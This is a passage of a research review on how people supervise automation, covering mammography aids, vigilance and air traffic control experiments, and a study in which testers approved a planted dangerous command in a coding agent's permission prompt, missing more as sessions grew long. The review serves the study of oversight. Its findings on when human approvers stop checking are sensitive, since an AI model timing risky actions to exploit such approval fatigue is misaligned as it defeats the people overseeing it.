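Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied omission in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004). CAD software marks suspicious regions on a scan. Twenty film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same films without them. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of cancers that the software had handled wrongly. Unaided readers detected 46% of the cancers that the software left unmarked, while readers who had the software detected only 21%. If the two groups were equally skilled, readers with the software missed more than half of the unmarked cancers they would have found without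 it.

These readers relied on the software's silence even though they had to judge every film. The fall alone does not prove that they read carelessly, since the ideal programmer in the earlier classifier example showed nearly the same fall, from 46% to 18%. Silence from good software justifies a stricter criterion in ordinary screening, but it was much weaker evidence in Alberdi's film set. The readers may have brought a habit that is sensible in the clinic into a test where it hurt their performance.

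Later experiments have found the same pattern. *The message matters*, a paper on how software should word its recommendations to mammogram readers, summarises studies by Melina Kunar, Trafton Drew and others. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly. When it fails to mark a cancer or marks the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they would without the software, and wrong marks also increase false alarms.

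Whether an aid helps on balance therefore depends on how often it is right, which the researcher decides in an experiment. Suppose that a correct mark raises detection by 10 percentage points and a missing mark lowers it by 25. If the software marks 90% of the cancers in the set, readers detect 6.5 points more cancers with it than without it. If it marks only half, they detect 7.5 points fewer. The two experiments would lead to opposite conclusions about the software, even though readers respond to the marks in the same way in both.

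### Rare cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Targets are far more common in experiments than in most real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per thousand women, whereas the usual laboratory search task has a target on half or all of the trials. Mammography is well suited to studying this difference because readers must judge each film separately, so if they miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare, the reason cannot be that they failed to look at the right time.

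Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compared the two conditions using the same mammograms in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists shared the extra cases, and none reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months after the hospital phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

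The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance. This pattern is consistent with radiologists using a stricter criterion when cancer is rare. The criterion may not explain all of it, because $d'$ was also lower in the clinic (about 1.4) than in the laboratory (about 1.8), but with only 50 films of each kind in the clinic, that difference could also be chance.

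The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how rare cancer was. The laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on them, and they read the films in one long sitting. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that real patients should, if anything, make people try harder in the clinic. They add that a cleaner comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory study with realistic rarity would require them to read thousands of healthy films.

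David Gur and colleagues had earlier found that the setting had the opposite effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had once judged in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. The set included extra abnormal cases. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory. If only high prevalence mattered, they should have found more cancers in the laboratory.

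Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that readers did better in the clinic in two earlier studies because they had help there that the laboratory lacked, such as computer-aided detection or extra ultrasound and magnified images. Soh and colleagues gave ten expert readers in Australia the same information in both settings. The readers' test ratings agreed moderately well with their own earlier clinical reports, nearly as well as two readings under identical test conditions agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest when the researchers withheld the patient's previous mammograms. Median performance was higher in the tests than in the clinic, apparently because readers detected more cancers, but the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

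The choice of films may account for part of that rise. Each reader's set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. That would fix the clinical detection rate at 50%, which the reader could easily beat on a second look without any change in skill. The mammography studies therefore do not show that laboratory tests always overstate readers' performance or always understate it, because prior images, extra scans and the selection of cases can each change the result.

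Experiments that vary rarity within one setting avoid some of these problems, but few exist. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found only 12 studies of how the reading context affects diagnosis from medical images, and only three of these varied prevalence. In one, six doctors' detection rate for blood clots in the lungs rose from 60% to 75% when the share of scans with clots rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, Gur's group analyzed the same 14 readers, who judged chest X-rays with the share of abnormal films set at five levels between 2% and 28%. Prevalence did not significantly change how well readers separated diseased from healthy films. Boone and colleagues note that 28% is well below the prevalence in many laboratory studies, so the result cannot rule out an effect at 50%.

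*The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, a reanalysis of those data by Gur's group, found that readers became slightly more confident that disease was present as it became rarer. When the share of films with interstitial lung disease fell from 28% to 3%, the average confidence rating rose from 17 to 21 for healthy films and from 35 to 39 for diseased ones. An ideal observer who knew the prevalence would have become less confident. The readers were told to treat the films as screening cases, so their expectations may not have followed the actual share of disease. Changing how often failures occur in an experiment may therefore not change how often participants expect them.

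*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether people find more targets when they expect targets to be more common. The researchers raised expectations by adding fake targets to a simulated screening task. In the second experiment, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity did not improve, so participants had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. The researchers judged the false alarm rate too high for real screening.

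Rarity can thus raise the miss rate even when someone examines every case. The most realistic comparison found a large difference, but the effect varies too much in size between studies to justify a fixed correction, such as multiplying a laboratory miss rate by two and a half.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent test of rare failures, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with the company's agent. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study instead of in their own code. As in Manual mode, the agent asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.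 The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto-mode classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

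The study kept the standard design's prompt and forced answer but removed the frequent errors. When a third of the suggestions in an experiment are wrong, participants soon discover that they need to check. Here, each tester met only one planted dangerous command, after a run of ordinary requests, and so had no earlier error to learn from. Although every tester had the command on the screen when they decided, about six in seven approved it.

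A stricter criterion probably cannot explain so many misses. If the danger was clear to anyone who read the command, $d'$ should have been high. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 4 would catch about 85% of failures even at a failure rate of 2%, if misses and false alarms were equally bad. More likely, many testers did not read the command closely or did not know enough to recognise the danger. The fall from 17% to 5% makes inattention the likelier explanation, since approval fatigue grows during a session and testers should not lose knowledge.

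The fall is also the study's best evidence that repetition matters, although it compares different testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say that it chose the command's position at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been faster or less careful from the start, or may have been doing different tasks.

The evidence on rarity is weaker because no group saw dangerous commands often. A catch rate of 13.6% is consistent with people missing rare failures, but the study cannot show how much higher the rate would have been if dangerous commands had been frequent. The study also did not separate rarity from repetition, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts and no harmful one has good reason to think danger is rare. An experimenter could separate them by giving everyone 60 prompts, varying how many of the first 59 are dangerous,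 and making the last one dangerous for everyone.

The figure also may not reflect how real users behave. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, which could have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, and it reports no false-alarm rate for either side. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The study therefore shows that the classifier blocked far more of these dangerous commands, but not how many harmless ones each side would have blocked.

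A person who must approve each action cannot be assumed to examine each one. Anthropic's testers answered isolated proposals, yet they missed most of the failures, a result one might have expected only from inattentive supervisors.

### What the design can measure

Prepared cases are useful because the researcher knows the right answer to each. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that nobody in a clinical trial knows how many abnormalities the radiologists missed, unless the cancers show up on later scans or cause symptoms. Such trials are also slow, and data collection for one comparison of computer-aided detection with double reading took more than seven years. In a laboratory, researchers can count every miss in an afternoon and show the same cases to people with different displays. Laboratory experiments are therefore well suited to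 testing, for example, whether an explanation helps people recognise a wrong suggestion once they are looking at it.

Researchers can also find out whether the advice changed a particular answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants first answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise. Suppose that the AI gives wrong advice on 20 yes-or-no questions, and that a participant's first answer is right on 12 of them and wrong on 8. After seeing the advice, the participant switches 3 of the 12 right answers to wrong ones and keeps all 8 wrong answers. The advice changed only three answers, but the participant's final answer matches it on 11 of the 20 questions, which can look like severe over-reliance. Researchers therefore also measure relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, which here is 9 of 12,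 or 75%. Relative AI reliance is the matching measure for good advice, and it shows how often people correct their own mistakes when the AI is right.

A drawback of this procedure is that it makes people study the case before they see the machine's recommendation. Programmers do not normally write a correction before reading the one an agent proposes. Someone who has already worked out an answer has at least looked at the evidence, so the procedure hides the shortcut that Anthropic's testers seem to have taken. Raees and Papangelis list measures that force people to think among the more successful remedies for over-reliance. A study that requires everyone to answer first may therefore be testing people who are already receiving part of a remedy.

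Short sessions hide another effect. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of help, on a person who receives it for the first time, from the habituation effect, which is the further change in someone who has had it all along. At any given decision $t$,

$$\text{overall effect}_t = \text{immediate effect}_t + \text{habituation effect}_t$$

If an aid raises accuracy by 8 percentage points at first but prolonged use lowers it by 6, the net gain is only 2 points. An experiment of 28 decisions may end before most of that loss appears. Some experiments also switch the aid on and off at random from case to case, which makes the two effects hard to separate because even the unaided decisions come from people the aid has already influenced.

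Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some participants have the aid throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Researchers could then detect habituation by comparing new users with long-standing ones at the same point in the trial, and could tell whether users' own skill had changed by comparing people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. Only two of the 274 trials in the review used even a simpler staggered design.

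Longer trials would still leave out the supervisor's decision to look at the machine. To measure that decision, an experimenter has to let the machine run without asking participants for answers.

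## Experiments in which people watch automation for failures

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computers that would warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions. The worry was that controllers would come to depend on the warnings and stop looking for conflicts the computer missed. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested this in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* with 40 university students, who each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours.

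Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths on the screen, each aircraft with a label giving its altitude and speed. The students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. They also had to report faulty altitude transmitters, which showed up as three Xs in a label. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs of aircraft. It caught 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end of the session. The researchers had told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that they were its backup. The other students had to find every pair themselves. The table compares how the two groups did on the two pairs that the aid missed.

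| Group | Students who found the early pair | Average time | Students who found the late pair | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s | 15 of 20 | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 s | 16 of 20 | 23.9 s |

Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to impair performance increasingly as the session went on. Aided students took twice as long as unaided students to find the early pair, but by the end the difference could have been due to chance. Over both pairs, students detected 35 of 40 with the aid and 36 of 40 without it. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate drop in detection. If the 40 observations in each group are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the aid's effect on the detection rate runs from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

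Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the students took their role as backup seriously, since both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness. The task probably also helped, because the aid did not report the Xs and even the aided students had to keep reading all sixteen labels. They had no work away from the screen, and each pair stayed at the same altitude for up to 90 seconds, which gave a slow search time to succeed. Thackray and Touchstone warned against applying the result to equipment that almost never fails. They thought studying such equipment might require long field studies, with occasional failures introduced into real or highly realistic work.

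### Engine gauges beside two other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants other tasks to do while they monitored the automation, which the radar study had not done. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment in detail.

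Twenty-four adults ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of one window, and switched pumps on and off in another to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Software monitored a third window, which showed four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a fault moved the pointer on one gauge off centre. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

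For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of 16 faults detected (88%) or 9 of 16 (56%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower level as 52%, which doesn't match 9 of 16.

According to the review, participants detected 33% of the failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The result fits her idea but doesn't establish it, since nobody measured what the participants believed. A sudden change from two failures in ten minutes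 to seven may simply have reminded them to look.

The difference affected how many faults the person and the software caught together. Across the two reliability levels, the software detected 72% of the faults on average. A person who catches 33% of the rest brings the total to 81%, while one who catches 82% brings it to 95%. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

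In a further experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all of the failures, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. People could therefore see the failures, but missed them when they also had two other tasks to do. This agrees with the radar study, in which students who had only a screen to watch kept finding what the aid missed.

The two studies also differed in how long a failure lasted. The earlier sampling arithmetic implies that someone who checks the gauges every 30 seconds will catch a third of ten-second faults, while someone who checks every 12 seconds will catch about 83%. The two groups' detection rates were close to these, so a modest difference in how often people looked could explain the whole result. If the aircraft in the radar study had stayed at the same altitude for only ten seconds, many of the students would have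 missed them, since even the unaided group needed 14 seconds on average to find the early pair.

### Failures every few minutes

The software in the gauge experiment failed far more often than most real equipment. At 88% reliability it missed two faults in ten minutes, or 12 an hour, and at 56% it missed 42 an hour. An aircraft warning system that missed nearly half of all engine faults would soon be replaced. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of why people lose track of automated systems, describes operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours of use, while the gauge software failed 120 million times as often even at 88% reliability.

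Parasuraman and colleagues argued that complacency would also limit performance with software that was 99% reliable or better. Theory partly supports this, because rare failures justify checking less often and requiring stronger evidence before intervening. But the experiment can't show how much worse detection would become. It found no significant difference between people who faced two failures in ten minutes and people who faced seven, but with only about six people in each subgroup, it could easily have missed a real difference.

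The instructions also make the 33% figure hard to apply to a workplace. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks now that software was monitoring the gauges, but also said the software was fallible and needed supervision. A missed fault did no damage and corrected itself. A pilot has more reason to check an engine gauge, but may also have flown for years without seeing the automation miss a fault.

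### One failure per person

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used the same kind of flight simulation but let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants who had all three tasks noticed the failure. This group did worse than people who performed the same three tasks but watched the gauges without automation, and more of its members caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well in both periods.

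Two failures an hour is still a high rate, but in this design participants cannot learn from earlier failures. A participant who meets the only failure late in the session has seen the machine work correctly until then, as an operator of mature equipment usually has.

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation's two errors were a miss, when it failed to report a target, and a false alarm, when it reported one that wasn't there. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Part of this gap probably arose because the false alarm gave people a report to examine, whereas nothing drew their attention to the miss. The two events may also have differed in how easy they were to recognise.

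Each of the 73 participants contributed only one answer, so the detection rate for the miss is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 45%. Even the upper limit is much lower than the 88% that the aided students achieved in the radar study, which suggests that the students' result depended on favourable conditions and does not hold for monitoring in general.

Single-failure sessions have their own weakness because they give participants little evidence of how often the machine fails. A machine that fails at random, once an hour on average, has a 61% chance of running for half an hour without failing, so a participant who sees no failures in that time cannot tell whether it fails hourly or once a decade. Participants' expectations must come mainly from what the researchers tell them and what they already believe about machines.

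Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, used instructions to change these expectations directly. Participants worked in an air traffic control simulation, some with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The researchers told participants beforehand how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some of them the expected level changed during the session. The automation missed one conflict, and participants detected this failure better if it came when they expected low reliability. They had seen no earlier failures, so the expectation alone changed how well they monitored.

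In the radar study, the researchers warned students that the aid would miss some conflicts. Such a warning can keep people alert for two hours, but an operator who hears it in training and then sees no failures for three years may not stay alert for as long. In the 2023 study, trust rose with time on the task before the failure, even though the session was short.

Bowden and colleagues also found that automation lowered participants' reported workload and left them feeling less engaged, but did not improve their performance on the tasks they still did manually. Automation may therefore free some of a supervisor's capacity without the supervisor putting it to good use.

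### Whether one failure makes people more careful

Researchers call it a first-failure effect when people handle the first automation failure they encounter worse than later ones. In a study with twenty failures, the average may hide a poor response to the first, and in real work the first failure may be the only one.

There is some good evidence for a first-failure effect. Merlo and colleagues reported in 2000 that people detected later failures better than the first. The radar study found a similar pattern in speed. Students with the aid were 14 seconds slower than unaided students to find the first pair the aid missed, but only 2 seconds slower to find the second. Both groups were getting tired by then, and the unaided students had slowed down considerably, so experiencing one miss may have helped the aided students keep up. However, all the aided students found the first pair, and five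 of them failed to find the second. The study therefore supports a first-failure effect on speed but not on detection.

The gauge experiment is harder to reconcile with a lasting effect. Participants whose software had constant reliability met either 20 or 70 failures over 100 minutes, yet they never caught up with the variable-reliability group while the software was running. This is probably because they learned nothing from many of these failures. The pointer went back to the centre after ten seconds, so a person looking at the fuel tanks never found out that anything had happened. In Foroughi and colleagues' study, trust fell among people who detected the automation's errors and rose among people who did not. A first failure may therefore make supervisors more careful if they notice it and more confident if they miss it.

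Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested for a similar effect among people working with a coding agent. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills each gave the agent six small programming jobs. The agent's code was correct in two of the jobs. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they decided when the work was ready to hand over.

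This was only partly a monitoring task, because participants reviewed finished code and knew when to review it. But like supervisors, they had to decide without a prompt whether to look further. They caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. Overall, the rate was about the same before participants had met a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

The timing of the visible failure may have mattered more. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next job, but only 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. The difference was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for job difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. If the difference holds up, a failure makes people more careful only briefly, and one correct job is enough to undo the effect.

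Detection improved from 28% in the first three jobs to 51% in the last three. By then, participants had seen the results of their first three jobs and could learn about defects they had missed. They had also had more practice, and no comparison group went without the feedback, so the study can't separate the effects of feedback and practice. The agent's failure rate was very high, with faulty code in four of the six jobs, yet participants still missed most of the silent defects.

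### What realism would cost

Researchers know that the machines in their experiments fail too often to be realistic, but realistic monitoring experiments take a very long time. The vigilance researcher A. Craig estimated that inspectors in some jobs meet about one critical signal in two weeks. At 80 working hours per signal, observing how one inspector responds to 30 signals would take 2,400 hours, or 60 weeks of full-time work. An experiment with 20 inspectors would take 48,000 hours.

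Making failures more frequent brings back the problem of learning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of how drivers react when automated steering fails without warning, describes the same trade-off. Researchers need to repeat a failure several times to estimate reliably how people respond and how much their responses vary, but people who meet a few kinds of failure over and over may become very practised at handling them.

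The alternative is to give each person one failure and recruit more people. If the true detection rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 30%, $\bar p$ is 0.4 and $n$ is about 93 per group, or 186 people in all. Smaller differences require more people, and distinguishing 50% from 40% takes about 387 per group.

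Testing 186 people for 40 minutes each takes 124 hours, which a laboratory can manage. A failure after 40 minutes is rare only in the sense that the participant has not seen one before. If each person had to work for 80 hours before the failure, the same comparison would take 14,880 hours, more than seven years of one person's full-time work. Experimenters can therefore study a first failure, but hardly ever one that comes after weeks of normal operation.

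This limits what the single-failure studies can show about long experience. Their detection rates of a third to a half come from people who had known the system for less than an hour. Months of faultless operation might lower these rates further. But over months of work an operator would also learn how the system normally behaves and in which situations it is weak, and that knowledge could raise them.

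### When missing a failure is reasonable

Moray objected that missed failures prove complacency only if people checked less often than they should have. This is a serious problem for the gauge experiment, because nobody worked out how often participants should have looked. Participants faced no penalty for a miss, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on the other tasks. Given those incentives, catching one failure in three might have been sensible.

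But the participants with variable reliability had the same instructions and, on average, the same number of failures to find, and they caught 82% of them while doing no worse at tracking or fuel management. The other group could apparently have caught many more failures without any measurable loss on the other tasks, so they were probably checking too little, even if nobody knows exactly how much checking is best.

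The results at the two constant levels of reliability support the same conclusion. To be sure of catching every ten-second failure, a person has to check at least 60 times in ten minutes. That is 30 checks per failure caught if there are two failures in that time, and fewer than nine if there are seven. Someone who weighed the effort of checking against its benefits would therefore check more often when the software was less reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues found no sign of this, although their subgroups were small.

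Recording where people look allows a more direct answer to Moray, because researchers can compare the checks people made with the checks the situation called for. Foroughi and colleagues recorded eye movements and found that participants who detected the failures looked at the central feed for longer and switched to it more often. This links detection to looking, but it doesn't show that the participants who missed the failures were complacent, because there was no standard for how much looking was worthwhile.

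### Boredom made in the laboratory

The psychologist Peter Hancock argued more radically in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that experimenters create the decline in vigilance they claim to discover. Participants must watch a dull display that they did not choose and have no reason of their own to watch, and the experimenters then record that attention fades. Hancock compared this decline to an iatrogenic illness, one that medical treatment causes.

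The radar study gives some support to his point. The students' average boredom rose from about 3 before the session to about 6 after it, on a nine-point scale. Volunteers in a two-hour session who will never see the display again have little reason to resist boredom.

Defenders of vigilance research can reply that many real jobs are dull and give workers no choice about what to watch. Researchers have also found the decline in vigilance in simulations of cyber defence, train operation and industrial process control. These simulations are more like real work, but the experimenter still imposes the task, so they address only part of the objection.

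Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because all the participants sit through the same dull session. In the radar study, unaided students took an average of 20 seconds to find two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30 seconds in the second. Yet in the same session, on the same screen, they found the three Xs as quickly at the end as at the beginning. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long monitoring mainly makes people worse at detecting events that take some thought to recognise. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants likewise got worse over half an hour when they had three tasks, but not when they had only the gauges.

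Boredom alone would not easily produce such differences between groups, though it could make every group perform worse than a motivated worker would. Hancock's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of a laboratory decline as a prediction of what would happen in a control room. It is a weaker reason to doubt that competing tasks impair monitoring, because the groups in that comparison were in the same laboratory.

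### Looking without noticing

Duley and colleagues (1997) tested whether people miss failures because they are looking somewhere else, as most of the explanations so far have assumed. They used the same kind of flight simulation but placed the engine gauges on top of the tracking display, so participants could check the gauges without moving their eyes from the target. Participants still detected the automation's failures poorly, which suggests that the earlier participants did not miss failures only because the gauges were in another window.

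They looked at the right part of the screen while attending to the target. In terms of the four steps to stopping a failure, the display had raised the chance of looking in time but not the chance of noticing. The finding also complicates the sampling explanation of the gauge experiment, because a detection rate of 33% could mean that people looked every 30 seconds and noticed every failure they looked at, or that they looked every 15 seconds and noticed half of them.

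Dissanayake and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their programmers, who wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all participants, gaze patterns differed somewhat between the silent defects they caught and those they missed, but among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, these differences shrank or reversed. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the jobs in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they caught a defect, they also went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% when they missed one, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

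Some participants ran tests that could not have revealed the defect, and others obtained evidence of it but misread it. Participants also could not reliably tell when their checking had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

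## Experiments that compare or combine the two jobs

Each experiment described so far studied one job, with its own participants, display and failure rate, and any of these could explain why the results differ. A fairer comparison puts both kinds of failure into one task, or keeps the task the same and changes only the person's job.

### Silence and wrong advice in one flight task

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a flight task in which people could make both omission and commission errors. Skitka worked on it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, which took just over an hour in all. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the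 right button before it recovered by itself. The markers and gauges produced 100 events, about one every 40 seconds.

Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. It gave no message for six of the events, and for another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the other instruments were always accurate.

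| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with no message from the aid: average missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction: average followed | 3.92 (65%) | Not possible |
| 88 others: average correct | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| All 100: average correct | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups had to find the six silent events for themselves, so the aid is the most likely reason that the group using it missed 13 times as many as the other group. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it made about 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events, 2.3 fewer on the silent events and 3.9 fewer on the wrong instructions, a net gain of 5. In Skitka's experiment, 12% of events were failures. If students behaved the same way at any failure rate, and the two kinds of failure stayed equally common, the aid would stop helping once about 20% of events were failures.

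The totals probably understate the benefit a little. They add up only if the unaided students, who received no instructions, got full marks on the six events where the aid's instructions were wrong. But these students responded correctly to only 82% of ordinary events.

The 65% commission rate and the 41% omission rate don't show that commission is the stronger bias, because only the omission rate has a baseline. The unaided group's omission rate was 3%, so the aid can account for about 38 percentage points of the 41%. Skitka had no matching figure for commission because the unaided group had no advice to follow, and some students might have pressed the same wrong button without any advice.

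The scoring also differed between the two kinds of error. A silent event counted as an omission error only if the student did nothing, so noticing the gauge but pressing the wrong button was not an omission error. A wrong instruction counted as a commission error whenever the student followed it.

Even with a baseline and equal scoring, the two rates could differ without any difference in trust. Suppose a student glances at the gauges every 20 seconds and never checks an instruction before obeying it. This student will catch half of the ten-second gauge events that the aid misses, but will follow every wrong instruction. The student trusts the aid equally in both cases. The rates differ because a routine glance can catch an event the aid misses, but catching a wrong instruction takes a deliberate check before obeying it.

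The errors do not seem to come from overestimating the aid either. It announced 94% of events, but the students who had it estimated 81% on average and still relied on it. The aid also did not improve their tracking or make the work feel easier.

### Controlling traffic and watching it

Around 2000, aviation planners were considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, while air traffic controllers mostly watched. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested what problems this change might cause. Fewer than 20 certified controllers both controlled and monitored simulated traffic, with an average of 11 aircraft on the screen in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. When in control, they had to find potential conflicts between aircraft and give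 instructions to resolve them. When monitoring, they only clicked a button to report a conflict. The researchers used the same traffic in both roles, but rotated the map and changed the call signs so that controllers would not recognise it.

Controllers missed 65% of the conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic. Whether they were in control or monitoring made no significant difference to how many they missed, but they detected the others earlier when in control, with an average of 251 seconds' warning compared with 197 when monitoring. This difference came entirely from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes.

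Nobody prompted the controllers in either role, so a missing prompt cannot explain the delay. A controller who keeps aircraft apart must work out where they will be in several minutes, so may notice a conflict while planning something else. Someone who only reports conflicts has less reason to plan. The monitors' clicks also had no effect on the traffic, which may have made early detection seem less important.

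The two-minute figure calls for caution. Controllers missed most of the conflicts in heavy traffic, so if the average covers only those they detected, it comes from about a third of the cases. The controllers were also monitoring pilots' decisions, and they may trust pilots more or less than they would trust a computer.

Metzger and Parasuraman found no effect of role on mental workload, possibly because resolving conflicts added about as much work as active control saved. An earlier study, *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), found instead that controllers reported lower workload when monitoring. They were also less aware of the traffic, but did not notice the loss.

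### When the machine presents the problem

A prompt can also have a drawback. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, had eight retired controllers resolve conflicts under two arrangements. In one, they watched the traffic as usual and pressed a key when they spotted a conflict themselves. In the other, the radar screen showed no aircraft until a computer detected a conflict. It then showed all the traffic, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, until the controller had resolved the conflict.

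Controllers who had been watching gave an instruction within 30 seconds of detection in 59% of cases, compared with 49% when the screen had been blank. The gap was similar at current traffic levels (56% against 46%) and slightly larger with 20% more traffic (64% against 51%). Mercer and colleagues suggest that the watching controllers already understood the situation when the conflict arose.

The way the researchers timed the controllers may explain part of the gap. The clock started when controllers with a blank screen first saw the aircraft, but for those who had been watching, it started at the key press, when they might already have been thinking about the two aircraft for a while. Controllers also complained that labels overlapped when the picture appeared, because they hadn't had a chance to tidy them. The researchers give no statistical test of the difference.

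Controllers with the blank screen responded more slowly after detection, but they rarely acted with less than 200 seconds left before the aircraft would come too close. When they were watching for themselves, they often acted that late, sometimes deliberately, because they were fitting the instruction into a larger plan. With the blank screen they tended to "see and fix", dealing with each conflict by itself. Of the four steps to stopping a failure, the computer's prompt made looking in time almost certain, but it left controllers with less understanding of what they were looking at.

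These controllers still had to devise the solution. A person who answers a ready-made proposal may need even less of the background, and so may know less of it when the proposal is wrong.

### Automation that recommends and automation that acts

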